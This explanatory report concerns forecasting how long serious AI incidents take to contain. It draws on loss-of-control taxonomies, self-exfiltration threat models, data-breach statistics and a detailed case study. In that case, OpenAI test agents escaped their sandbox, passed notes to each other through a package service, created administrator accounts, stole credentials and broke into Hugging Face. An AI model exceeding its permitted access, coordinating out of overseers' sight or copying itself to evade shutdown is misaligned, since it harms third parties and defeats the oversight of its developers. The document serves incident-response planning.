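# Forecasting how quickly a serious AI incident could be contained once detected

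## What containment means and why its speed is forecast

The people responsible for a computer system usually need time to stop the damage from an incident, even after they know about it. This time to containment runs from detection, when a responsible person or system recognises that an incident is under way, to containment, when the incident can no longer spread or do further harm. Security teams have long recorded it for data breaches and malware. AI has added new kinds of incident, such as a model misbehaving while it has access to other people's computers, or the theft of the model itself. People who plan for these incidents want to know in advance how long the harm would continue after detection.

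How hard an AI system is to stop depends largely on where it runs. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run it. The file does nothing until a computer, usually a cluster of specialised chips in a data centre, loads it and starts a process, a running program that an operator can end. Developers keep the weights of most of the strongest models on machines they control, and customers send requests through an account. The developer can close the account or switch the model off. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because it has published the weights for anyone to download.

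An agent is an AI model set up to take actions with tools over many steps. It might write and run code, send email or log in to other services, so ending the agent's process does not undo what it has already started elsewhere.

### Which incidents count as serious

Much of the writing on serious AI incidents concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts such events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It plots twelve scenarios from the literature on these two axes and divides the plot into three bands. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.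 "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes outcomes such as human extinction. The line between the lower two bands is the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. The axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, so the plot ranks scenarios but does not estimate how long any of them would last.

Some governments now treat AI incidents as a matter for emergency planning. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that large developers must identify, respond to and report. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That paper uses "catastrophe" only for losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse.

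Definitions like these can bias a forecast of duration. If an incident must persist to count as serious, then serious incidents are slow to contain by definition, and a case where a developer shut down a dangerous model in ten minutes is left out of the record. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds to this bias by reserving the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits planning for catastrophes, but for forecasting it is better to define seriousness by the harm an incident did or could have done, regardless of how long it lasted.

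### The stages of a response

The usual vocabulary for incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* set out a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a final review. Its replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), rearranged the cycle but kept most of the terms.

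A stolen email password illustrates the stages (the times are invented). On Monday at 09:20, a clerk types a password into a fake login page, and an intruder starts reading the clerk's mail. At 09:00 on Tuesday, monitoring software flags a login from an unfamiliar country. An analyst reaches the alert two hours later, calls the clerk, and at 11:20 concludes that an intruder is in the account, which completes detection. Dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a system before detection, is 26 hours. The analyst then works out what the intruder has touched, and at 11:50 contains the incident by disabling the account and ending its open sessions. Eradication means deleting the rule the intruder had added to forward mail to an outside address, and replacing every password exposed in the mailbox. Recovery is complete when the clerk is back at work on a clean account.

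By these times, containment took 30 minutes. But suppose the analyst learns at 16:00 that the intruder had used the mailbox to trick a colleague, whose account stays open until 16:10. The incident could keep spreading until then, so containment took 4 hours 50 minutes and the 11:50 log entry was wrong. Nelson and colleagues say that judging an incident's magnitude is often one of the hardest parts of a response. They warn that a superficial check can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.

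The alert at 09:00 does not count as detection, because an alert is only a possible sign of an incident. NIST noted in 2012 that an organisation may see thousands or even millions of these signs a day, many of them false, and that detection may be the hardest task of all. Some responders also delay containment on purpose, steering an attacker into a sealed-off system to gather evidence by watching what the attacker does.

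Published incident durations often cover more than containment. When NIST wrote the 2012 guide, organisations usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, but by 2025, according to Nelson and colleagues, recovery often took weeks or months. That time includes rebuilding systems and restoring data, so containment may have come on the first day.

AI incidents pass through the same stages, but less smoothly. In ordinary software the same input produces the same fault, so a responder can reproduce the fault and show that a repair works. Microsoft's security team points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, and that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. Microsoft's guidance for AI incidents is to block known bad inputs and restrict access within the first hour, extend the block to related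 variants within 24 hours, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. A forecaster would still need to know how often teams meet these targets.

### What has to be cut off

Four cases cover most of the ground, and responders have to cut off something different in each.

When a model misbehaves on its developer's own machines, the developer has to end a process. Gruetzemacher puts such incidents in the mildest of three classes, where the response disrupts at most one data centre and the developer may not need outside help.

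When criminals or states use AI for cyberattacks, responders have to cut off accounts. The AI provider can close the account the attacker was using, but each victim has to find and disable any of its own logins that the attacker has taken over.

When thieves copy a model's weights, responders have to contain a file. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that nobody can "unrelease" weights, and that a government might have to coordinate with every party that holds them. They conclude that preparation for this case should focus mostly on preventing the theft.

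In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. Responders then have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which the escaped system still depends on a few identifiable machines. After that, copies might lie dormant on consumer devices and restart once the emergency measures end, so Gruetzemacher wants the threat eliminated before anyone relaxes containment. The most drastic measures on Gruetzemacher's scale include shutting down power supplies.

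This last case is the least familiar. Rogue deployments are copies of an AI system that run without authorisation or oversight. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote in its June progress report that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

### Base rates and distributions

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. Someone forecasting how long a house will take to sell would start with how long recent sales in the same town took, then adjust for the particular house. There are few past cases of serious AI incidents, so the forecaster has to use records of related events, such as data breaches, malware clean-ups and leaked software, and judge how closely each resembles the case at hand.

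A single number rarely summarizes those records well. Suppose ten invented incidents took 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 24, 72 and 1,000 hours to contain. The median, the point that half the cases fall below, is 5 hours. The average is 112 hours, even though nine of the ten incidents were contained within 72. A distribution like this, in which a few very long cases dominate the average, is called heavy-tailed. "About five hours" and "about five days" are both accurate summaries of these incidents, so a planner who hears only one of them will prepare badly.

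For every duration t, a useful forecast gives the probability F(t) that the time to containment, T, is no more than t. The median is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%, and the 90th percentile is the t at which it reaches 90%. A forecaster who gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles tells a planner how long containment might take in a lucky, a middling and a bad case.

Responders may never contain some incidents. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they never contain a theft. F(t) then rises towards 70% but never exceeds it. The median still exists, but there is no 90th percentile, and the average is infinite. If the chance of never containing the theft is more than one half, the median is "never". Forecast forms for stolen weights need to allow that answer.

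### Decisions that turn on the answer

Staffing is one decision that depends on the containment forecast. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. If most of the harm comes in the first hour after detection, a company needs people on call who can act alone. If containment is likely to take weeks, it also needs relief shifts and outside contracts.

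Who should have the authority to shut a system down depends more on how fast the harm grows. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leadership may be responsible for high-impact decisions. Waiting for an executive does little harm if an incident unfolds over days, but a great deal if it unfolds over minutes. Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers for accidental failures. These are automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. If a system actively resists, Gruetzemacher prefers graduated steps that people authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A company choosing between the two needs to know how long authorisation takes, because that delay is part of the time to containment.

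How much an outside agency can help also depends on how long an incident lasts. Under the scheme in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate containment where necessary. The scheme is based on a US rule for laboratories after an organism escapes. If a developer can stop a misbehaving model in an hour, a notice sent at the deadline would arrive after containment, while a day's delay in responding to stolen weights or self-copying systems could use up the period when coordination would help most.

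Spending on monitoring leads to earlier detection, which helps most when an incident gets harder to contain as it grows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs up to Level 5, where few containment options remain, and argues that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. If so, there will be early signs to detect. But Bova, in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how evaluators track AI capabilities on limited budgets and found that the usual approach is vulnerable to substantial lags. These lags occur before detection, so they don't count toward the time to containment as defined here, but they may leave responders with a bigger incident by the time it is detected.

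### What the preparedness literature offers

Wasil and colleagues examined in 2024 whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies: loss of control, stolen weights, and the use of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. They proposed that, in the 48 hours after warning signs of loss of control appear, the government halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. They also proposed regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, resident inspectors, a dedicated emergency unit and drills. The 48 hours is a planning window, and the scenario starts from warning signs at a company that still has its model, so the proposal offers little guidance on how long containment would take once a system had got out.

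In July 2025 RAND, a US policy research institute, published a fuller treatment, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). RAND found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when tested. Open-weight models were even harder to monitor because users can modify them with limited oversight. Developers' published safety frameworks gave no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND judged that conventional defences such as firewalls and malware detection were essential but might be insufficient, and might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before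 anyone noticed.

Poor detection lets an incident grow before responders start work, and the lack of an agreed threshold for an emergency slows the response itself, because people who already know that something is wrong must still argue over whether it is an emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend agreed criteria for detection, escalation protocols that developers rehearse, and containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". They do not give a figure for "rapid" in their main findings.

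A later RAND exercise showed that not knowing who is responsible for an attack can also delay the response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they had to identify the attacker before choosing. Many thought current capabilities were insufficient, and some feared that an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the agents had already spread widely before play began, so this pessimism applies to containment that starts late.

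Planning has not caught up since. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, says that existing incident response models are not tailored to the risks of frontier AI, and calls for tested playbooks and for exercises that include model theft. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published the same month, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

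A search found no published numerical forecasts of how long an AI incident would take to contain. Stix and colleagues expressly decline to put numbers on the risk. The closest forecast in the right format is for a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, titled *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024). It covers when such a model would arrive, not how long anyone would need to stop it. An early-2025 snapshot, based on two forecasters, gave a median of November 2026, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and October 2027.

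## Deciding when the clock starts and stops

A forecast of time to containment needs a start and a stop that an outsider can look up, and a real incident has several candidates for each. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took anywhere from five and a half hours to 64 days to contain them, depending on which start and stop you choose. OpenAI's technical report gives times for the main events, many to the minute, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

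### The incident from April to July

OpenAI tests and trains its agents in closed environments. It meant to isolate these environments from one another and, in most of the relevant runs, from the internet. The agents shared one internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 20 April an agent wrote a file to that service, the first such file OpenAI has found. In May agents began using the service to leave each other notes, and on 26 May they reached the internet through it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some disallowed internet access.

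The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI model can exploit flaws in software. Most of the damage came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part. On 26 June, ExploitGym agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

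Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC). They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again, and over the following days they exploited further flaws that the rebuild had not fixed.

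The agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet. At 04:38 on 11 July they first obtained private data from a Hugging Face server, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

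At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in the research network. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine and created another administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, agents solved one of the tasks OpenAI had set them.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. The same day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut the research agents' outbound network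 access.

By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down and that its weights were locked away. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, which was from the same family and had been handling a small amount of traffic.

### One incident, sixteen durations

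Four of these events could reasonably start the clock, and four could stop it. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July, so the stopped runs and the first containment measures have separate columns here.

| Start | First runs stopped (19 July) | First broad containment (20 July) | Workloads reported shut down (23 July) | Last known checkpoint shut down (29 July) |
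|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team notices disallowed access (about 26 May) | 54 days | 55 days | 58 days | 64 days |
| Staff investigate an alert and let the run continue (27 June) | 22 days | 23 days | 26 days | 32 days |
| Responders open a security incident (5 July) | 14 days | 15 days | 18 days | 24 days |
| An alert leads to the shutdown (19 July) | 5.6 hours | 1 day | 4 days | 10 days |

The choice of start matters more than the choice of stop. Moving the start from 19 July back to late May adds 54 days to any column, while moving the stop from 20 to 29 July adds nine days to any row. This is probably true wherever people overlook or dismiss early signs, because most of the delay then comes before anyone decides to act.

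### Choosing a start

The earliest possible start is the first act, which here would be the file of 20 April, 90 days before the July alert. This is the right start for estimating an incident's total harm, because harm can begin before anyone notices. But investigators can only reconstruct the first act afterwards, and its date may move as they search further back. OpenAI describes the April file as the earliest confirmed one that year. Starting at the first act also combines dwell time, which better monitoring can shorten, with time to containment, which faster decisions and better tools can shorten.

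Starting the clock at the first signal has a different problem, which is hindsight. Investigators who know how an incident ended can pick out the log entry that should have revealed it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but at the time they were mixed in with many others that turned out not to matter. Two investigators could also choose different signals as the first.

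An alert has a timestamp, so its timing is much easier to settle. But OpenAI had at least three relevant alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Counting only the alert that led to a shutdown leaves out the ones that staff dismissed, so an organisation looks faster the more warnings it ignores.

The last candidate for the clock's starting point is the moment responders reach the correct diagnosis. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, but it had already been stopping runs since the previous evening. By this measure, containment began before the clock started. Responders often have to act before they understand the incident, so a full diagnosis is a poor point from which to measure how fast they act.

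Detection falls between the alert and the diagnosis. It is hard to decide whether it had happened by 27 June, because responders knew that agents were using a package service to pass messages and reach other machines, but did not conclude that this was an incident that required them to stop the run. If recognising an incident means calling it one, detection came on 5 July, when responders opened a security incident. If it is enough to know facts that meet a written definition of an incident, detection came by 27 June, and arguably in late May, when a team saw internet access that OpenAI had disallowed.

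The second reading is better for a forecast question because it doesn't depend on the judgement of the people whose speed is being measured. A company can't make its response look faster by waiting to call something an "incident". A manager deciding how many responders to hire may still want the shorter interval, from the decision to act until containment, because more staff would do little to reduce a delay caused by a decision not to act. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, and forecasters could also use such rules as a written definition.

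### Choosing a stop

Stopping the clock when the harm halts can be misleading, because harm can halt for reasons unrelated to the response. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents, including every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified, stopped at around the start of 12 July. The researchers don't know why. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. Someone watching only the activity might have thought the attack was ending on its own, but agents were copying Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, and others attacked OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

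It is better to stop the clock when responders cut the access that makes further harm possible. This is closest to containment as defined here, and it leaves a record, such as a closed account or a blocked connection. But responders can't easily know whether another route remains. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights over the package service. Shutting down only the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have prevented that.

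Waiting until responders have secured every copy resolves some of this doubt, but it usually measures something closer to eradication than containment. The checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July was a running copy of a dangerous model family, and OpenAI reports no harm from it. By then OpenAI had cut the research agents' outbound access and blocked ExploitGym, so the copy may have had no way to do damage. A forecaster who cares about harm would stop the clock on 20 July, while one who cares about whether the incident could resume would wait until at least 29 July.

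A reported containment date can also be too early, because an incident log records what responders believed at the time. Staff had reported the workloads shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI stopped the remaining training and use of the model on 25 July and found another checkpoint on 29 July. A researcher who completed the record on 24 July would have entered 23 July as the date when every copy was secure, six days too early.

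### Recurrence after a partial fix

Responders can observe that an incident has not spread for some period, but nobody can directly observe that it can no longer spread. A usable definition of when the clock stops therefore has to include a waiting time.

On 5–6 July, responders took 5 hours 26 minutes from opening the incident to bringing the rebuilt service online. At 12:56 on 6 July the system blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, which was evidence that the fix worked. The fix held for just under 47 hours. If containment required 24 quiet hours, the incident would have counted as contained on 7 July, but it would not have if containment required 72.

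Even those 47 hours overstate how well the fix held, because OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity evaluations for part of that time, and agents can't break out while they aren't running. Agents reached the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. A waiting period is therefore most informative when the system is running again under normal conditions. If the developer has shut the system down permanently, the absence of further breakouts is little evidence that the fix works, but this hardly matters because the shutdown itself contains the incident.

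The July events must then be recorded as either one incident or two. If they are counted as two, both responses look quick, with the first taking about five hours on 5–6 July and the second about a day on 19–20 July. A single incident would have lasted 15 days from the first formal response, and agents broke into another company during that time. Splitting cases this way makes incidents look more frequent and containment look faster. It would be especially misleading for a planner because the damage at Hugging Face happened between the two responses.

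A waiting time of 14 days would have caught both the return on 8 July and the checkpoint that turned up six days after staff reported everything shut down. A longer wait would catch more, but it would delay the scoring of every forecast, and over several months a large developer might well have an unrelated incident in the same systems. Fourteen days is a judgement based on one case, so a forecaster with records of many recurrences should use those to choose the period.

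### The victim's clock

Hugging Face had contained its part of the incident six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's technical timeline, puts the agents inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. That fits the interval from 04:38 on 11 July, when private data first left a Hugging Face server according to OpenAI's record, to 14:14 on 13 July, when the last action Hugging Face recovered took place. Some accounts give four and a half days. The summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* covers actions from 02:28 on 9 July, but the earliest actions took place on a third party's machines, before the agents had reached Hugging Face.

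The end of the intrusion is fairly certain. Hugging Face dates its decision to cut the agents' access to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' transcripts match this date. The detection time is less certain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, containment took at most 14 hours and 14 minutes.

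Hugging Face's security software had picked up signs of the attack before anyone responded. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the software had connected the signs and identified an attack, but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. According to noze, the software never connected the signs while the attack was running. The disagreement affects the measurement because detection by software counts as well as detection by a person. The delay before anyone was paged is part of the time to containment on Hatagale's account, but dwell time on noze's. Even if detection came at the start of the break-in, containment took no more than 58 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

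| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first gain forbidden access | 11 July | 26 May |
| Staff first notice | Probably 13 July | About 26 May |
| Responders cut the agents' access | 13 July | 20 July |
| Company announces the incident | 16 July | 21 July |
| Clean-up | Foothold removed and affected machines rebuilt by 16 July | Last known checkpoint shut down on 29 July |

Each company could contain only part of the incident. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them running. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk by OpenAI, dates the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure from 8 to 19 July, so they continued after Hugging Face was safe. OpenAI could stop the agents but had to rely on Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials.

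If the clock starts with OpenAI's decisive alert and stops with the end of the harm at Hugging Face, the containment time is minus six days, which is meaningless. A forecast question therefore has to say whose systems it covers and take both times from that organisation's side of the incident. If it covers everyone affected, the clock stops when the last of them has contained the incident.

Cleaning up also took Hugging Face, the victim, more work than cutting off access. It rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a SANS course on testing the security of AI systems. On 16 July the company was still replacing more credentials as a precaution.

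### Cases with no recorded end

Some incidents are still going on when the record ends. Researchers call these cases censored, because only a minimum duration is known. OpenAI's eradication work is an example. In its account of the response, OpenAI says it started a full rebuild of the compromised systems and began changing the encryption keys on the stored checkpoints, but it gives no end date for either. We therefore know only that eradication took more than 10 days from the alert of 19 July.

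Hugging Face's detection time is uncertain in another way, since the record gives a range instead of a minimum. On the Monday reading, a statistician would enter the time to containment as between zero and 14 hours rather than treat a midpoint as exact.

Leaving out censored cases makes containment look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to still be open when observation ends. Suppose responders contained three incidents after 1, 3 and 10 days. A fourth was still open when its log ended after 2 days, and a fifth was still open after 30 days. The median of the three contained cases is 3 days. Treating the other two as contained when last observed also gives a median of 3 days, so it doesn't correct the bias.

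The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each case for as long as someone was watching it. At each time when one or more cases end, it multiplies the share still open by

1 − (cases contained at that time ÷ cases open and under observation just before it).

On day 1, responders contain one of five cases, which leaves 80% open. Observation of the fourth case ends on day 2, leaving three under observation. On day 3, responders contain one of those three, and the share still open falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. On day 10, they contain one of the last two, and the share falls to 27%. This is the first time it drops below half, so the estimated median is 10 days, more than three times the figure from the finished cases alone. In the notation used earlier, F(3) is 47% and F(10) is 73%. These data are not enough to estimate the 90th percentile, because more than a quarter of the estimated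 distribution lies beyond the last observed containment.

This method assumes that the reason a record ends has nothing to do with how long the incident would have lasted. Published incident reports often break that assumption. A company may publish when it believes the work is nearly over, or stop giving updates when the work is going badly. Incidents that nobody detects are missing altogether because they have no start time to measure from.

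### A question that can be settled

The following question applies these choices to a model that its developer still runs. The dates and the 14-day period are illustrative.

Forecasters estimate how long an AI developer will take to contain an incident in which an AI system running on the developer's computers obtains internet access or administrator rights that the developer had forbidden. The question covers the earliest such incident that staff detect in 2027 and that the developer describes in a public report by 30 June 2028, and it is void if no developer publishes such a report. The clock starts when any employee or contractor of the developer first has evidence of the forbidden access, whether or not that person considers it an incident. The clock stops when responders have shut down the AI systems involved or cut off their forbidden access, provided that no AI system in the same computing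 environment obtains such access again within 14 days. If one does, the clock keeps running from the original start until the next stop that meets this condition. Times come from the developer's report, except where an independent investigation with access to the developer's records gives a different time, which then replaces the developer's. If the source gives only a date, the clock starts at 00:00 UTC or stops at 23:59 UTC on that date. Forecasters give a probability for each answer: under 6 hours; 6 hours to under 1 day; 1 day to under 7 days; 7 to 30 days; more than 30 days; not contained by 30 June 2028.

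An incident can qualify without reaching another company, so the question also covers cases that a developer stops in minutes. This avoids selecting only slow cases, although developers are probably less willing to publish a report about an incident that had no consequences. The deadline is at least six months after any qualifying detection, which leaves time for late discoveries like the July checkpoint.

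The question links events by computing environment because linking them by model would have missed a connection in July. The agents that regained administrator rights on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but they used a key that the earlier agents had stolen. However, linking by environment means that two unrelated break-ins in the same environment can count as one long incident if nobody deals properly with the first.

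If its dates were moved back a year, OpenAI's incident would resolve as "more than 30 days". Staff saw disallowed internet access in late May. The repair of 5–6 July failed within 14 days, but the measures of 20 July held as far as OpenAI has reported, so containment took about 55 days. OpenAI might object that it treats the May activity as a precursor and has no evidence connecting some of it to the attack on Hugging Face. In Willison's chronology, OpenAI also started training its highly persistent model on 11 June, after the May sighting. A question that linked events by model could therefore run from 27 June to 20 July, about 23 days, and resolve as "7 to 30 days". Either rule is reasonable, but forecasters need to agree on one before the incident happens.

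## Using data-breach response times as a base rate

Organisations have contained far more data breaches than AI incidents, and security firms publish yearly figures on how long this takes. The best-known source is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The average breach in that study lasted 247 days, with 183 days to identify it and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Only the 64 days correspond to time to containment, so using the 247-day figure would overstate it by a factor of almost four.

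### What each dataset measures

IBM pays the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to collect its data, and then analyses the results. For the previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews with managers and technical staff at 600 breached organisations. The durations are therefore what interviewees reported, not times taken from logs. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm. IBM counts any event that may put confidential records at risk as a breach, so many of its cases have no attacker. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, attributes 23% of cases to human error and 22% to IT failures.

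IBM's definition of "contained" is less clear. The 2025 report treats recovery as a separate stage, which ends when business is back to normal and the organisation has paid any fines and regained its customers' confidence. But Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025) says IBM's time to identify and contain a breach includes restoring services. If that is right, the harm stopped some time before the 64 days ended.

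Two other large datasets measure only dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates targeted attacks for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days, based on 661 cases that the security company's own responders handled, mostly at small firms. The law firm BakerHostetler also reported a median of three days from first access to discovery in 2025.

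The SANS Institute has published two surveys that separate detection from containment. For *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, Greene (2026) surveyed security staff about attacks on logins and other digital identities. *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) covers industrial sites such as power plants and factories. Only about one in five of the industrial organisations had an incident in the past year, so its percentages for detection and containment times are probably based on about 70 organisations. Neither survey's headline findings define "contained" or make clear whether containment time is measured from the attack or from its detection.

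| Source | Sample | Who reports | Detection | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organisations in 16 countries | Staff, in interviews | Mean of 183 days | Mean of 64 days |
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks investigated in 2025 | Outside investigators | Median of 14 days | No figure |
| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Outside responders | Median of 3 days | No figure |
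| Greene | Security staff, mostly in the US | Survey respondents | 68% of organisations within 24 hours | 55% within 24 hours |
| SANS Institute | More than 330 industrial security staff | Survey respondents | Almost half of incidents within 24 hours | 60% within 48 hours |

### How months and days can both be right

IBM's mean of 183 days to identify a breach can be consistent with Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, because a minority of very long cases can raise a mean far above the median. Mandiant's clients include such a minority. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy type of malware, went undetected for 393 days on average.

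Mandiant's and IBM's samples also differ. Ransomware gangs want their victims to know about the attack, which keeps dwell times short. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victims learned of the attack from the attackers. IBM's study could count a misconfigured database as a breach, and that can go unnoticed for longer because no attacker announces it.

Sophos's median dwell time depends heavily on which cases it includes. The median was two days for customers whose networks Sophos already monitored and five days for organisations that called Sophos in for an emergency. In the previous year's report, the overall median fell from four days to two because Sophos had added monitored customers to the sample, as SecurityBrief UK noted. That change would have lowered the median even if nobody had become faster at detecting attacks.

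The containment figures conflict in the same way. The SANS surveys suggest a typical case takes a day or two to contain, while IBM's mean is 64 days. A few very slow cases could account for much of this gap by raising IBM's mean. IBM's cases are probably also more serious, because each involved at least a few thousand records, whereas respondents to the SANS surveys may have counted attacks they stopped before losing anything.

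### The engineers' case against averages

People who run large websites have argued for years about a similar statistic, mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average time needed to restore a service after a failure. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, used simulations to show that MTTR is poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. Its incident data came from three companies, which had recorded 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents (Nash, 2022).

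The average for any period depends heavily on how many very long incidents fell within it. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) plots monthly averages of simulated repair times, all drawn from the same heavy-tailed distribution, and the chart still appears to show trends. A manager looking at a real chart like that might reward or blame a team for results that were due to chance. De Vesine and Luck's *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* adds that judging teams by MTTR creates perverse incentives.

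An alternative is to track the share of incidents a team handles within a fixed time. The software company GitLab aims to bring more than 80% of serious incidents under control within 30 minutes, according to its *Incident Metrics*. A share like this is one point on the curve F(t), and a single disastrous case barely changes it. The SANS percentages have the same advantage.

The mean still matters for budgeting. If each day of an uncontained incident costs about the same, the expected cost of ten incidents depends on the mean, and a budget based on the median would be far too small. But forecasting a single incident requires the distribution, which the mean alone doesn't determine.

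### From a mean to a distribution

IBM publishes the mean but not the median, so a forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution. A common choice for durations is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the duration follows the normal bell curve. It suits delays that multiply one another, as when poor logs make every later step take twice as long. Two numbers define it: the median, and σ (sigma), which measures how widely the logarithms spread. They are related to the mean by

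mean = median × exp(σ²/2), so σ = √(2 × ln(mean ÷ median)).

Suppose the median is 20 days, which is an assumption and not an IBM figure. The mean of 64 days is 3.2 times as large. The natural logarithm of 3.2 is 1.163, doubling it gives 2.326, and the square root is about 1.53. In a normal distribution, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so here it is

20 × exp(1.28 × 1.53) ≈ 141 days.

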